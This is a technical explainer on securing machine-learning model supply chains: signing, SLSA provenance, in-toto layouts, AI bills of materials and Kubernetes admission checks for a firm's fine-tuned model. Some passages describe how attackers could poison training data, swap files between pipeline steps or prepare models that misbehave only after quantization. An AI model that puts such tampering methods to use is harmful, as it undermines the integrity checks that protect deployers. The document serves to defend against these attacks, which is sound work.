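Far fewer systems check signatures than could. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that producers have adopted OMS, but that enforcement is still manual when a server downloads a model. The closest thing to an automatic check it identifies is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, the widely used software for running containers on a cluster. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products.

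There seems to be no published figure from 2026 for the share of public models that are signed. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports only that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found just two verified organisations on Hugging Face with signed commits in any repository. Those signatures cover recorded changes to a repository, whereas an OMS signature covers a complete model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) also covered Hugging Face, but both studies predate OMS. The share is probably small, but this is a guess based on how few publishers have announced that they sign their models.

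### Data, training and converted copies

An OMS signature contains no evidence about the data, the training code or the training run. Signing helps to prevent dataset poisoning, as Red Hat says, but only if the data is changed after it is signed and the training job checks the signature. The project plans to include information from model cards in the signed statement, which would stop other people from editing a card unnoticed.

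The publisher's signature on B doesn't cover Q either. A signature would no longer cover a model even if only the file format changed and every weight stayed the same. The firm therefore has to sign Q itself. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on a quantized file proves who released it but not that the releaser made it faithfully from the signed original. The firm relies on the provenance record of the merge-and-quantize job for that link.

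## Recording how the model was made

The merge-and-quantize record links Q to B and A, but the firm also has to show where A came from. Every job in the pipeline must therefore write a provenance record as it runs, and a verifier must check that the records fit together. SLSA publishes a general format for these records, a predicate that goes inside a signed in-toto statement.

### A provenance record for the training job

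SLSA calls any such job a build, a term that Google extended to training. Suppose the firm now makes the contractor run the training job on the firm's own build service, so that the service writes the record. In simplified notation, the record for A might contain:

```
subject:                 A, sha256 c7e8...
predicate type:          SLSA provenance, version 1
buildDefinition
  buildType:             adapter-training, version 3
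  externalParameters:    repository: support-adapter
                         branch: main
                         settings file: train.yaml
  internalParameters:    GPU driver version
  resolvedDependencies:  B, sha256 41d0...
                         P, sha256 83bc...
                         code and settings, git commit 7b3e...
                         training image, sha256 20fa...
runDetails
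  builder.id:            the firm's build service, isolated GPU jobs
  metadata:              run 1184, start and finish times
  byproducts:            training log, sha256 ee91...
```

The subject is the job's output, and `builder.id` identifies the platform that ran the job. SLSA defines the platform as everything a verifier has to trust to run the job faithfully and record it accurately, including the hardware and the staff. A verifier must accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. If a record names the firm's build service but carries the contractor's signature, the verifier has to reject it, even though the signature is valid.

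`buildType` identifies the template for the job and should point to a document that explains the parameters and how to start a run. Values that never change between runs belong in the template, because every value in the record is one more thing to check.

`externalParameters` holds the values the contractor can set. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a verifier has to check each one against its expected value and should reject unrecognised fields. The number of passes over P could go here, but SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a file beside the code, so that the commit identifier covers both the code and the settings. This is more useful than the hashed hyperparameters that Tan and colleagues propose, because anyone with access to the repository can open the file at that commit and check whether it specifies three passes.

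`internalParameters` holds values that the platform sets itself. These are optional and mainly help with debugging. A verifier who trusts the platform needn't check them. The metadata and byproducts are also for later investigation. SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file as a byproduct, but a training log is worth including because it is hard to reproduce.

The `resolvedDependencies` field links A to its parents, but it is the weakest part of the record. SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level. If the contractor's code downloads 5,000 extra records during the run, a service that hashes only the declared inputs will leave them out of the record. The firm can prevent most of these omissions by cutting off the job's network access and giving it only files that the service has already hashed.

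Honest mistakes can leave the same gap. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) replayed 714 public pipelines built with a tool called Data Version Control and examined when a team may reuse an old check because its inputs haven't changed. It warns that dependency information is often wrong. If the evaluation job's list of dependencies omits the tokenizer, for instance, a new tokenizer won't trigger a new test, and the firm will approve Q using a different model's score.

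Even with a complete list, someone has to read the code. The contractor could commit a script that stops after one pass regardless of the settings file, and the record would still correctly identify that script.

### Build levels

SLSA's *Build* grades build platforms by how hard it is to forge their records.

| Level | Requirement | What forging the record for A would take |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | nothing, as there is no record |
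| L1 | the platform generates a record, which may be unsigned or incomplete | editing a text file |
| L2 | a hosted platform generates and signs the record | a deliberate attack, possibly an easy one, such as a training script that reads the signing key |
| L3 | the platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's steps | exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers |

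The firm needs L3 for the training job because the contractor writes the code that runs there. According to SLSA, reaching L3 usually means significant changes to an existing platform. On a GPU cluster, one of those changes would probably be to how models are cached. Operators like to keep a large base model on the machine between jobs, but a job that can alter that copy can influence the next job. The service would have to make the copy read-only or hash B again before each job. Hashing it takes 30 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

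Engineers may also want to use the same service to train from interactive notebooks, which are less isolated. SLSA requires a separate `builder.id` for a less isolated mode like this, so that a gate can accept records from isolated jobs and refuse those from notebooks.

### Who may do each step

A SLSA record covers one job, whereas an in-toto layout covers the whole pipeline. Besides the required steps and their permitted signers, it lists the files that may enter and leave each step. Preferably several project owners sign the layout, so that a thief with one owner's key can't replace it. It has an expiry date, four months ahead in in-toto's *Layout Creation Example*. For the training step, the firm's layout might read:

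```
step:       train
key:        training job
command:    train --config train.yaml
materials:  REQUIRE P.jsonl
            REQUIRE B/model.safetensors
            MATCH P.jsonl WITH PRODUCTS FROM preprocess
            MATCH B/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM download
            DISALLOW *
products:   CREATE A.safetensors
            DISALLOW *
```

Materials are the files that go into a step, and products are the files that come out. The `MATCH` rules put the steps in order, since training can only use a P that preprocessing has produced.

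Each list ends with `DISALLOW *`, which is easy to forget. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the rules permit any file that no rule forbids, so without this line the verifier would accept an altered P even though it doesn't match the product of preprocessing. The `REQUIRE` lines cover files that were never recorded. The in-toto tool records only the files passed to it, so if the job runs without declaring P, its list of materials contains nothing to match or forbid.

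*Getting started* also lists the command among the things verification checks, but according to the layout example, a different command generally produces only a warning. Verification could therefore still succeed if a contractor changed the number of passes on the command line. This is another reason to keep the setting in a file, which the layout can treat as a material.

### Following the chain from I back to D and B

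Every job produces a record, and four of the firm's records matter here. B and Q are folders, so in practice a job should list a digest for every file in them, but the table gives digests only for the weights.

| Step | Input digests | Output digest |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocess | D 5a1e... | P 83bc... |
| Train | B 41d0..., P 83bc... | A c7e8... |
| Merge and quantize | B 41d0..., A c7e8... | Q 9f2c... |
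| Package | Q 9f2c..., serving software 77d3... | I 6d47... |

The verifier starts with the image that the cluster is about to run and works backwards:

1. It hashes I, gets 6d47... and finds the packaging record with that output. The record lists Q as 9f2c...
2. It finds the merge-and-quantize record with the output 9f2c... The inputs are B and A.
3. For A, it finds the training record with the output c7e8..., whose inputs are B and P.
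4. For P, it finds the preprocessing record with the output 83bc..., whose input is D.
5. No job in the pipeline made D, B or the serving software, so the verifier compares their digests with the firm's approved list. For B, it also checks the publisher's signature.

At each step it also checks that the right identity signed the record.

Suppose an intruder replaces P on the file server after preprocessing. The training job hashes the replacement, records the digest e219..., and produces a different adapter because the data is different. The digests of Q and I therefore change too.

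| Link | Earlier job's output | Later job's input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q to I | 38ce... | 38ce... | match |
| A to Q | d05b... | d05b... | match |
| P to A | 83bc... | e219... | no match |
| D to P | 5a1e... (approved list) | 5a1e... | match |

Every signature is valid, and each job recorded its inputs correctly. The only sign of the attack is that no preprocessing record lists e219... as its output. This gap also shows that the file was swapped after preprocessing finished and before training began.

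The intruder might try to repair the chain by running the preprocessing job on an altered D. That would produce a genuine record for e219..., but the record's input would not be on the approved list. Last year's P is harder to block because it has a genuine record that leads back to a D the firm once approved. The firm therefore has to remove old datasets from the list as well as add new ones.

The link from Q to I needs one more check, because a packaging record can show that the job received Q, but the job might have put another file in the image. An in-toto layout can include an inspection, which is a command that the verifier runs. The layout example uses an inspection to unpack an archive and compare its contents with the product of an earlier step, and the firm could do the same with I. The packaging format doesn't make this comparison. ModelPack, a CNCF (2025) specification for packaging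 models the way container images package software, treats model files as opaque binaries and carries only part of their metadata.

### Large and changing datasets

D has 52,000 records, so one digest of the file is enough. A pretraining corpus can have millions of documents spread over many machines, and with a single digest, changing one document would mean hashing the whole corpus again. To avoid this, the pipeline can put the documents in a Merkle tree, the structure used in transparency logs, and record only the root hash.

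*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes such a tree and gives the example of a corpus with 15 million documents. The owner could use about 24 digests to prove that one document is in the corpus, without disclosing the others. A proof for one record in D would need 16. Proving that a document was *not* in the corpus is harder. The owner would have to disclose every document's digest or build the tree in sorted order, and either method would rule out only an exact copy, since changing one comma changes the digest.

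If the data keeps changing, as in a live table of support tickets, the pipeline has to freeze a snapshot, hash it and train on that copy. The firm should keep the snapshot, because an investigator can do little with a digest of data that nobody still has. If a customer later asks the firm to delete a record, a Merkle tree lets the firm delete the text, keep its digest and still check the remaining records against the root.

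C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that an attacker can poison a model even with genuine data, by tampering with the data's order or its split into training and test sets. (C2PA is a standard for signed histories of media files, which its developers have extended to models.) The training record should therefore include the split and the random seed that sets the order. Some research prototypes save time by hashing only randomly chosen batches.

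### Adapters, checkpoints and quantized copies

C2PA lists both the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" of an adapter trained with LoRA, the most popular method, and notes that the adapter can't work without its base. When the two are used together, C2PA lets a company describe the adapter as a fine-tuned model whose ingredients include the base, or describe the pair as an ensemble, in which case the base is listed twice. C2PA hasn't yet published guidance on ensembles, so two companies might describe the same arrangement differently.

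Merging can hide a mismatch between versions of B. Q has two parents, A and B, and B is also a parent of A. Suppose the publisher has released two versions of B with the same architecture, both validly signed and on the firm's list. If the contractor trains A on the first version and the firm merges it into the second, every input digest will still have an approved source, the chain will look complete, and the merge will probably run without an error. To catch the mistake, the verifier needs an extra rule that the training and merge records must list the same version of B.

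A training job saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as it runs. If the job for A crashes after the second pass and a new job continues from the saved checkpoint, that checkpoint is an input to the new job and needs its own record. Without one, an intruder could replace the file unnoticed before the new job loads it. C2PA recommends treating each checkpoint as a model in its own right, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients. It accepts a record for the final model alone if no intermediate checkpoints exist or the publisher won't base a release on them.

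The same B and A can also yield different versions of Q, depending on the quantization tool, its settings and any sample text it uses to decide how to round. Liu and Tsai note that SLSA's general fields could hold these inputs and settings, but nothing requires a producer to fill them in. They call for a profile, an agreed set of rules for using the format, to make the fields mandatory. Quantizing takes far less computation than training and is more likely to produce the same bytes twice, so with these details the firm could repeat the job and compare digests.

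Sharif's proposal for quantization includes recording the largest and the mean squared difference between the original and rounded weights in every layer. A verifier would reject a model whose differences exceed a set limit. This might expose somebody who changes weights during quantization. It would help much less against the attacks that Liu and Tsai describe, in which an attacker prepares a full-precision model to misbehave only once it is quantized, because the rounding itself can be normal.

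Many teams already record their training runs in an experiment tracker such as MLflow, which stores settings, scores and output files. These logs are usually unsigned, and anyone with write access can change an old entry. The build service can hash the log when the job ends and put the digest in `byproducts`. If someone edits the log later, it will no longer match the digest, but this check won't catch false scores that a script writes during the run.

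### What the other formats add

C2PA manifests can serve much the same purpose as SLSA records. A manifest holds the file's digest, a signature and a list of ingredients with their own digests. It can be stored in a separate file, which is useful because most model and dataset formats have no room for one. A "collection data hash" covers many files at once. One entry in C2PA's example uses SHA-1, and a firm that copies the example should replace SHA-1 with a newer hash function because attackers can construct two files with the same SHA-1 digest. The Atlas prototype uses trusted hardware to sign C2PA records.

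Bills of materials can also record lineage. CycloneDX has a pedigree field for a component's ancestors, and SPDX, the other main format, has a "descendant of" relationship, so the list for Q can show B as an ancestor. These lists help the firm find every affected model when somebody discovers a fault in a library or dataset. But an engineer may have typed in an entry that no job confirmed. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that addresses this by labelling each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and pointing to the evidence.

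Sharif's document covers the longest stretch, from the training data to a signature on every answer the model gives. It has little standing so far because it is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Sharif, of CyberSecAI Ltd, is its only author. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and expires on 2 October 2026. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, which is Sharif's aim and not a decision by the task force.

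The design also fits the firm's pipeline poorly. Each record contains the hash of the previous record, whereas SLSA uses the digest of the input file. If the firm had to reissue the record for P, say to correct a typing error, the later records would no longer link to it even though P hadn't changed. The draft mentions fine-tuning but defines no record for it, so the firm couldn't list both B and P as parents of A. Its procedure for checking the full chain also goes straight from deployment to the original weights, skipping the quantization record.

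| Format | Covers | Link to a parent | Signature | Main gap for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | one run of one job | digest of the input | build platform | list of inputs may be incomplete |
| in-toto layout | all steps and permitted signers | rule that matches files between steps | project owner, plus each party for its own step | tool omits files that nobody declares |
| C2PA manifest | history of one file or collection | ingredient with a digest | whoever makes the claim | no guidance on ensembles |
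| CycloneDX or SPDX | inventory of models, data and software | pedigree field or relationship | possible, but often absent | entries may be unconfirmed |
| Sharif's draft | training data to model output | hash of the previous record | issuer of each record | no record for fine-tuning |

Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX offer no cryptographic verification of lineage. This objection is fair for an unsigned list, but a producer can sign one, and C2PA suggests using its own manifests to sign SPDX files. The firm could reasonably use SLSA records for each job, a layout for the pipeline and a signed CycloneDX list for the finished image. It would need C2PA only if a customer asked for it.

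### The G7's minimum elements for AI

The US agency CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries have agreed on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), known in English as *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*, sets out 50 elements in seven clusters. (SBOM stands for software bill of materials.)

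| Cluster | Minimum elements | Example for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, about the list itself | author, version, data format name, data format version, author signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship | generated "after build" |
| System level properties | name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input/output properties, intended application area | Q, the serving software and the connections between them |
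| Models | name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references | Q, SHA-256, 9f2c... |
| Dataset properties | name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | D, 5a1e..., contains personal data |
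| Infrastructure | software, hardware | runtime libraries and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | security controls, security compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing | access controls on the service |
| Key performance indicators | security metrics, operational performance | robustness score, uptime |

These minimum elements are not mandatory, although the agencies note that some countries may already require certain elements by law. The agencies also expect producers to supply the minimum elements for ordinary software, which CISA updated on 29 July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, the AI list is likely to change as the technology develops.

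The guidance is less strict about lineage than a chain of provenance records. It puts a model's predecessor under "description", along with capabilities and limitations, and doesn't ask for the predecessor's digest there. A firm could satisfy it by writing "fine-tuned from B". A better record would list B as a separate model with its own hash and link the two models through the dependency relationship. An author without access to the model file may enter its hash as unknown, which is honest but means a deployment gate has no hash to compare. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself says a bill of materials isn't sufficient and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

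### A working pipeline and four remaining gaps

Open-source software can already produce signed training records. *Demo 3* uses Tekton, which runs pipelines on Kubernetes, and Tekton Chains, an add-on that signs their results. The user creates a signing key, gives the pipeline access to a container repository and starts the pipeline. A short Python script loads data, trains a model, computes its accuracy and pushes the result to the repository. Tekton Chains adds a signature and an attestation of how the pipeline made the model, and the user verifies both with the public key.

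The demonstration is small, and its summary is still marked as needing revision. Loading, training and measuring all happen in one script, so a single record covers all three steps and couldn't show whether a file was swapped between loading and training. The firm would have to split its work into separate Tekton jobs to get the four records in its chain. Using Tekton doesn't determine the SLSA build level, because SLSA grades a particular installation, including its hardware and operators, rather than the program.

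Sun and Evans (2026), both of Dell, describe a larger combination of tools in the abstract of a talk for an OpenSSF event on 6 October 2026. They name four gaps in current practice: fragmented lineage, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could alter unnoticed. Their pipeline uses Marquez to collect lineage, SLSA and Sigstore for the artifacts, and remote attestation for the machines. Adapters put events from MLflow and OpenLineage, a common format for lineage events, into signed tokens. They report that the pipeline detects unverified or out-of-order stages, but the abstract gives no error rates or running costs.

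Signing tools for models exist, so models go unsigned mostly because people haven't adopted the tools. Fragmented lineage looks harder to fix, because every team and supplier has to produce records that others can link to their own. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that most mechanisms handle isolated parts of a model's life and rarely connect them. More of the studies proposed architectures or prototypes than tested their designs in realistic production settings. When there are no lineage records, researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights.

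Better record-keeping can't protect against a compromised training environment, since an intruder who controls the build machine can make it sign false records. The Build Environment track, a draft addition to SLSA, would have verifiers compare the machine's state at start-up with known-good values.

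## Writing and enforcing the deployment rule

The firm now has a signed record for every step from D and B to I. It still has to write its list of required claims as a rule that software can apply, and run that software at points where nobody can deploy a model without passing its check.

### The rule in pseudocode

The rule takes an image's digest and either admits or refuses the image. The limits of 90 days, 30 days and 0.80 are invented.

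```
WITHDRAWN           digests that nobody may run any more
APPROVED_BASES      B 41d0...
APPROVED_DATASETS   D 5a1e...
APPROVED_SOFTWARE   training image 20fa..., serving software 77d3...,
                    reviewed code commits

check(image):
  refuse if the request names the image by tag and not by digest

  # who released it, and when
  require a release statement about this digest,
    signed by the release service within the last 90 days

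  # how it was made
  follow the provenance records back from the image
  for the image and every artifact behind it:
    refuse if its digest is in WITHDRAWN
    if one of the firm's jobs made it:
      require a provenance record with
        signer:    the build service
        builder:   isolated jobs
        workflow:  the approved file for this step, main branch
    otherwise:
      require its digest on the approved list for its kind
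  refuse if training and merging used different versions of B

  # what it contains
  find the model that went into the image; refuse if there is none
  require for that model:
    format:       safetensors
    test report:  signed by the evaluation service, score 0.80 or more
  require for B:
    scan report:  signed by the download service within the last 30 days,
                  with no findings

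  admit
```

The rule admits a deployment only if it reaches the last line, so a missing record blocks deployment just as a wrong one does. The rule requires a digest because anyone with write access to the registry (the store from which the cluster fetches images) can move a tag such as "latest" to another image. Safetensors is a file format that stores weights without executable code. The rule reads the workflow from the provenance record because the firm signs with a key it holds itself. With keyless signing, the rule could read the workflow from the certificate.

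The age limits keep old releases from staying deployable forever and force the firm to repeat its scans as scanners are updated to detect new malware. An example in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the manual for a program that applies such rules on a cluster, accepts a scan only if it started and finished between two fixed dates. A firm that wants to accept scans from the last 30 days would therefore have to regenerate the policy regularly.

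Anyone who can edit the rule can admit any model by adding its digest to a list, so the policy file needs as much protection as the signing keys. Infosecurity Magazine recommends signing policy files too. Sigstore's program can download a policy from a web server, but only if the administrator also supplies the policy's SHA-256 digest, so an intruder on that server can't change the rule undetected.

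### Why "has a valid signature" is too weak

Anyone with an ordinary web account can obtain a valid signature through Sigstore. Chainguard's *Example Policies*, a collection of sample rules for Sigstore's program, includes one that covers all images and names the certificate authority and the log, but no signer. An attacker could alter an image, sign it through a new GitHub account and pass this check. A stricter Chainguard sample accepts only certificates that GitHub Actions obtained for one workflow on the main branch.

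A loose pattern can undo that strictness. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, the manual for another program that checks images on a cluster, includes an example pattern that matches any workflow in any GitHub repository. The example is meant to show the syntax, but a firm that copied it would accept an attacker's workflow as well as its own. A later example requires a specific organisation, repository and workflow file, and allows only the main branch or a version tag.

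A model signed by a trusted party can still break a site's deployment rule. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test cluster that refused a model that a signature check alone would have admitted. The cluster trusted the signing key, but the model's signed bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL licence, and the site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

The rule also needs to check the record's contents. In Sigstore's program, an administrator can require a type of attestation without setting a condition on its contents. The program then checks only that a trusted party signed an attestation of that type. If the firm required a test report this way, a genuine report that Q scored 0.40 would satisfy the rule.

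### Where to check

Google recommends verifying a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it as the starting point for another training run. For the firm, this means checking B before training and I before deployment. The firm can check I at three points before it enters service.

| Place | When the check runs | What it does well | What gets past it |
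|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion into the registry | once per artifact | slow work, such as following the lineage, scanning and testing | images from another registry, and later changes |
| Cluster admission | when someone creates or changes a workload | a quick check that covers every team on the cluster | files that a container fetches after it starts |
| Loading | when the server reads the weights | checking the bytes that will run | faults that were there before anyone signed the weights |

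The checks complement each other, but a firm with time for only one should probably start with the admission check, because it is the hardest for a hurried engineer to bypass.

### The promotion gate

Tan and colleagues propose a gate for the promotion step. It applies whenever an artifact is about to enter a trusted environment, whether for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate receives the artifact together with its training and release claims and carries out up to four kinds of check:

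1. It checks that the claims follow their declared format and that the artifact's file format is safe to load.
2. It verifies Sigstore signatures and in-toto provenance, if there are any.
3. It scans software packages and model files for malicious code without running them.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from tools that watch the artifact run, such as attempts to open network connections, start other programs or write unexpected files.

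The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes a machine-readable record of the decision. It quarantines artifacts when there isn't enough evidence to allow or block them. This option is necessary because Tan and colleagues don't assume that publishers sign their models, and blocking every unsigned model would keep out much of what the public hubs offer.

In their walkthrough, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub for fine-tuning. The release claims lack a signing identity, and the files are in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate applies its format policy, then extracts and scans the embedded scripts. It quarantines the artifact and records the missing claims, the scan findings and possible fixes, such as repackaging the model in an allowed format or supplying a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox (an isolated machine for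 running suspicious files), it can load the model there, and a high-risk signal such as an unexpected outbound connection would change the decision from quarantine to block.

To repackage a pickle file, the team usually has to load it, which is the dangerous step, so it should do the conversion in the sandbox too. If the publisher later signs the original, that signature won't cover the converted file.

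The position paper has an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on a copy of the PyTorch attack, on malicious models collected from Hugging Face and on models with planted backdoors. They plan to measure its coverage, the delays it causes and the work it creates for reviewers. The reviewers' workload may determine whether the gate is usable, because if most downloads end up in quarantine, people will learn to release them without looking.

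### Admission to the cluster

On Kubernetes, every container runs in a pod, the smallest unit that the cluster starts. To run I, a user requests a pod from the cluster's central service, the API server. The Kubernetes documentation defines an admission controller as code that intercepts such a request after the server has verified the sender's identity and permission, but before the server stores the request. Controllers that may modify the request run first, followed by controllers that may only accept or reject it. If any controller rejects the request, the server stops processing it.

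Checking a signature means fetching additional data about the image from elsewhere, and according to Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, this requires a dynamic admission controller. The API server sends the request to a separate program through a webhook, which is a call to a web service, and waits for the answer. For I, it goes like this:

1. The firm's deployment tool requests a pod that runs I.
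2. The API server passes the request to the controller.
3. The controller replaces any tag with a digest, so that the check and the later download refer to the same image.
4. It fetches the signatures and attestations for that digest and applies the policy.
5. If the policy passes, the API server stores the request, and a machine in the cluster downloads I and starts it.

This arrangement is simple because one controller checks signatures for the whole cluster before any machine downloads the image (Kubernetes, 2023). According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, a validating webhook should make the final decision, because other programs can still modify a request after a mutating webhook has processed it.

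Kyverno is a general policy engine for Kubernetes with a policy type for images. In simplified notation, the firm's policy might read:

```
kind:                  ImageValidatingPolicy
validationActions:     [Deny]
failurePolicy:         Fail
matchImageReferences:  every image in the firm's registry
attestors:             release  (certificate of the release service)
                       build    (certificate of the build service)
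attestations:          provenance  (SLSA provenance, version 1)
validations:           every image has a signature by release
                       every image has a provenance statement signed by build
                       the provenance names the isolated builder
```

The pattern in `matchImageReferences` is easy to get wrong because the policy checks only images that match it. This policy would not check an image from a different registry, so the firm needs another policy that refuses images from any other registry.

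By default, Sigstore's policy-controller refuses any image that no policy matches, but it checks only namespaces (separate areas of a cluster) that have opted in through a label. A team that never adds the label can therefore deploy images unchecked. An administrator can instead have the controller check every namespace except those with an exclusion label, though Sigstore warns that this can disrupt the system's own namespaces.

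The policy-controller requires an image to pass every policy that matches it, but the image passes a policy by satisfying any one of the authorities listed there. If the firm lists the release service and the evaluation service in the same policy, meaning to require both, an image with a test report but no release signature would pass. To require both, the firm has to write two policies or add a further condition that counts the signatures.

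Both programs check statements about the image in the request. Following the chain back through Q and A to D and B takes longer, and the API server waits 10 seconds for an answer by default and 30 at most. The firm can instead have the promotion gate follow the chain and sign a short statement that the image passed a particular version of the rule. The admission controller then needs to check only that statement and the list of withdrawn digests, which may have changed since promotion.

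### A signed container that fetches unsigned weights

Image I contains Q, so its digest covers the weights. But a 5 GB model makes an image slow to build and move, so an engineer might replace Q with a start-up script that downloads it. The new image's digest covers the script and the download address, but not the file at that address, which can change later. The admission controller finds a valid signature on the image and admits it. An attacker who can replace the file on the storage server can then control the model without failing any check on the cluster.

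One remedy is to package the weights as an image and attach it to the pod as an image volume, a set of files that the container can read. The pod request then contains the weights' digest, which the controller can check. Mikhalev's cluster does this with a Kyverno policy, which requires the weights to come from the internal registry, be named by digest, and have a trusted signature and a signed bill of materials that declares an allowed licence. Mikhalev tests the policy every day and after each change with one pod that the cluster must admit and six that it must refuse, each for the rule it breaks. This remedy requires a controller that supports image volumes, and Kubernetes' built-in hook for image policies, ImagePolicyWebhook, doesn't cover them.

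The firm can instead check the files just before the server starts. Sigstore's model validation operator, introduced in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, adds an init container to the pod, which must finish successfully before the main container can start. The init container runs the `model_signing` program to verify that the weights match a signature from the signer the firm has specified. If verification fails, the server doesn't start. For Q, hashing would add about 10 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

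The operator acts only on pods that carry a certain label at creation. A pod without the label starts unchecked, so Sigstore overstates the protection when it says this ensures that only verified models ever run. The firm can close this gap with an admission policy that refuses any model-serving pod without the label. The operator also supports only one set of verification settings per namespace, and Sigstore calls it alpha software. Red Hat's version was still a Tech Preview on 5 August 2026, according to the company's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026).

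Ayushi and Sharma (2026), in *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, combine OMS signatures, this operator and Kyverno policies that block workloads with unsigned models. They list quantized models and models with merged adapters among the cases where verification still fails. Q is a quantized model with a merged adapter, so the operator has to check the firm's own signature on Q.

Checking weights at admission would give quicker feedback, because the cluster would refuse the pod outright. But the controller can't hash a large model in time. Hashing B would take 30 seconds, the longest the API server will wait, not counting the download. Sigstore is exploring a way to check a signed manifest without downloading the model's files.

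### Between checking and loading

Files can still change between a start-up check and the moment the server reads them. In Sigstore's example, the init container and the server share a storage volume. If another job can write to that volume, it can replace Q after the check passes and before the server loads it. The attacker needs good timing only on the first start, because Kubernetes doesn't rerun init containers when only the main container crashes and restarts, so the server may load a file on Friday that the firm last checked on Monday.

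The surest way to avoid this is to hash and load the same copy. The server can read Q into memory, compute the digest and use those bytes only if the digest is correct. Gan and Ghodsi's prototype does something similar on the GPU. A simpler method is to copy Q to storage that belongs only to this pod, check the copy and then let the server mount it read-only. Infosecurity Magazine's advice to verify digests on every load and reload would also cover the restart.

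All of these methods rely on the machine that does the checking, and someone who controls that machine can skip the check. To prevent this, the firm would have to encrypt the model and withhold the key until the machine had proved what it was running.

### Six cases

The table below shows the firm's rule applied at the promotion gate, with the three outcomes that Tan and colleagues propose. For comparison, it includes a weak rule that admits anything with a valid signature.

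| Case | What the checks find | Weak rule | Firm's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chain | I 6d47... leads back to D and B, with the right signer at each step | admit | allow |
| Wrong signer | a valid signature on an altered image, from an unknown GitHub account | admit | block |
| Unapproved dataset | correct signatures throughout, but the chain ends at a dataset that is not on the list | admit | quarantine |
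| Unsigned hub file that can run code | a pickle checkpoint with no signer, offered as a new base model | refuse | quarantine, then block if a sandbox run looks dangerous |
| Revoked older version | last year's image with a genuine signature, on the withdrawn list | admit | block |
| Signed image, weights fetched later | a correct signature on the image, but no model in its lineage | admit | block |

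The firm quarantines an artifact when a person could reasonably supply what is missing. For example, the data team may have forgotten to add a new dataset to the list, which a reviewer can settle in a few minutes. The firm should block an artifact when approval would be the wrong fix. If an image has the wrong signature because an engineer built it on a laptop, the engineer should rerun the job on the build service, even if they acted honestly, because nobody can confirm what happened on the laptop.

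The gate catches the image in the last row only because the rule requires a model in the lineage. An engineer or attacker could instead leave Q in the image and add a script that downloads a different model to replace it. The chain would then be complete, and the gate would allow the image. To stop this, the firm has to block the container's outgoing connections, which Tan and colleagues recommend anyway, or check the weights as the server loads them.

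An admission controller can accept a pod, with or without a warning, or reject it, but it cannot quarantine it. The firm should therefore settle doubtful cases at the promotion gate, before anyone tries to deploy.

### Starting in audit mode

Switching on the full rule tomorrow would probably block several of the firm's own working services, because some jobs don't write their records yet. Most enforcement tools have a trial mode for this situation. Google Cloud's *Enable dry-run mode* describes a mode in which Binary Authorization, Google's service for checking container images, allows every image and logs the ones its policy would have refused. Kyverno's equivalent is the `Audit` action, and Sigstore's policy-controller has a `warn` mode that shows the person deploying what is wrong.

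The firm can review the log each week, fix the jobs that produce incomplete records and turn on blocking one namespace at a time. At the start, it should set a date for turning on blocking, because a gate in audit mode doesn't stop an attack and can easily stay in that mode for years. A firm can also leave a gate in audit mode by accident. Kyverno's sample policy `require-vulnerability-scan` uses `Audit`, so despite its name, it won't block any deployments if a firm copies it unchanged.

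### When the verifier is down

A webhook's `failurePolicy` setting determines what the API server does when the controller doesn't respond. `Fail`, the default, rejects the request, while `Ignore` lets it through. ImagePolicyWebhook has a similar setting, which the sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation sets to allow requests.

Under `Fail`, a verifier outage doesn't stop pods that are already running. But the cluster can't start new ones, so if a machine breaks or traffic doubles during the outage, the service can't replace the lost pods or add more. `Ignore` avoids this, but an attacker who can overload the verifier for a few minutes can deploy anything during that time.

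For a cluster that runs models in production, `Fail` is the better choice, provided the firm runs several copies of the verifier and exempts the verifier's own namespace. Without the exemption, a verifier that has crashed completely might be unable to restart, because its own pods would need its approval. The firm should also keep the verifier's dependencies few. If the verifier has to contact a public log for each decision, an outage of that log blocks the firm's deployments.

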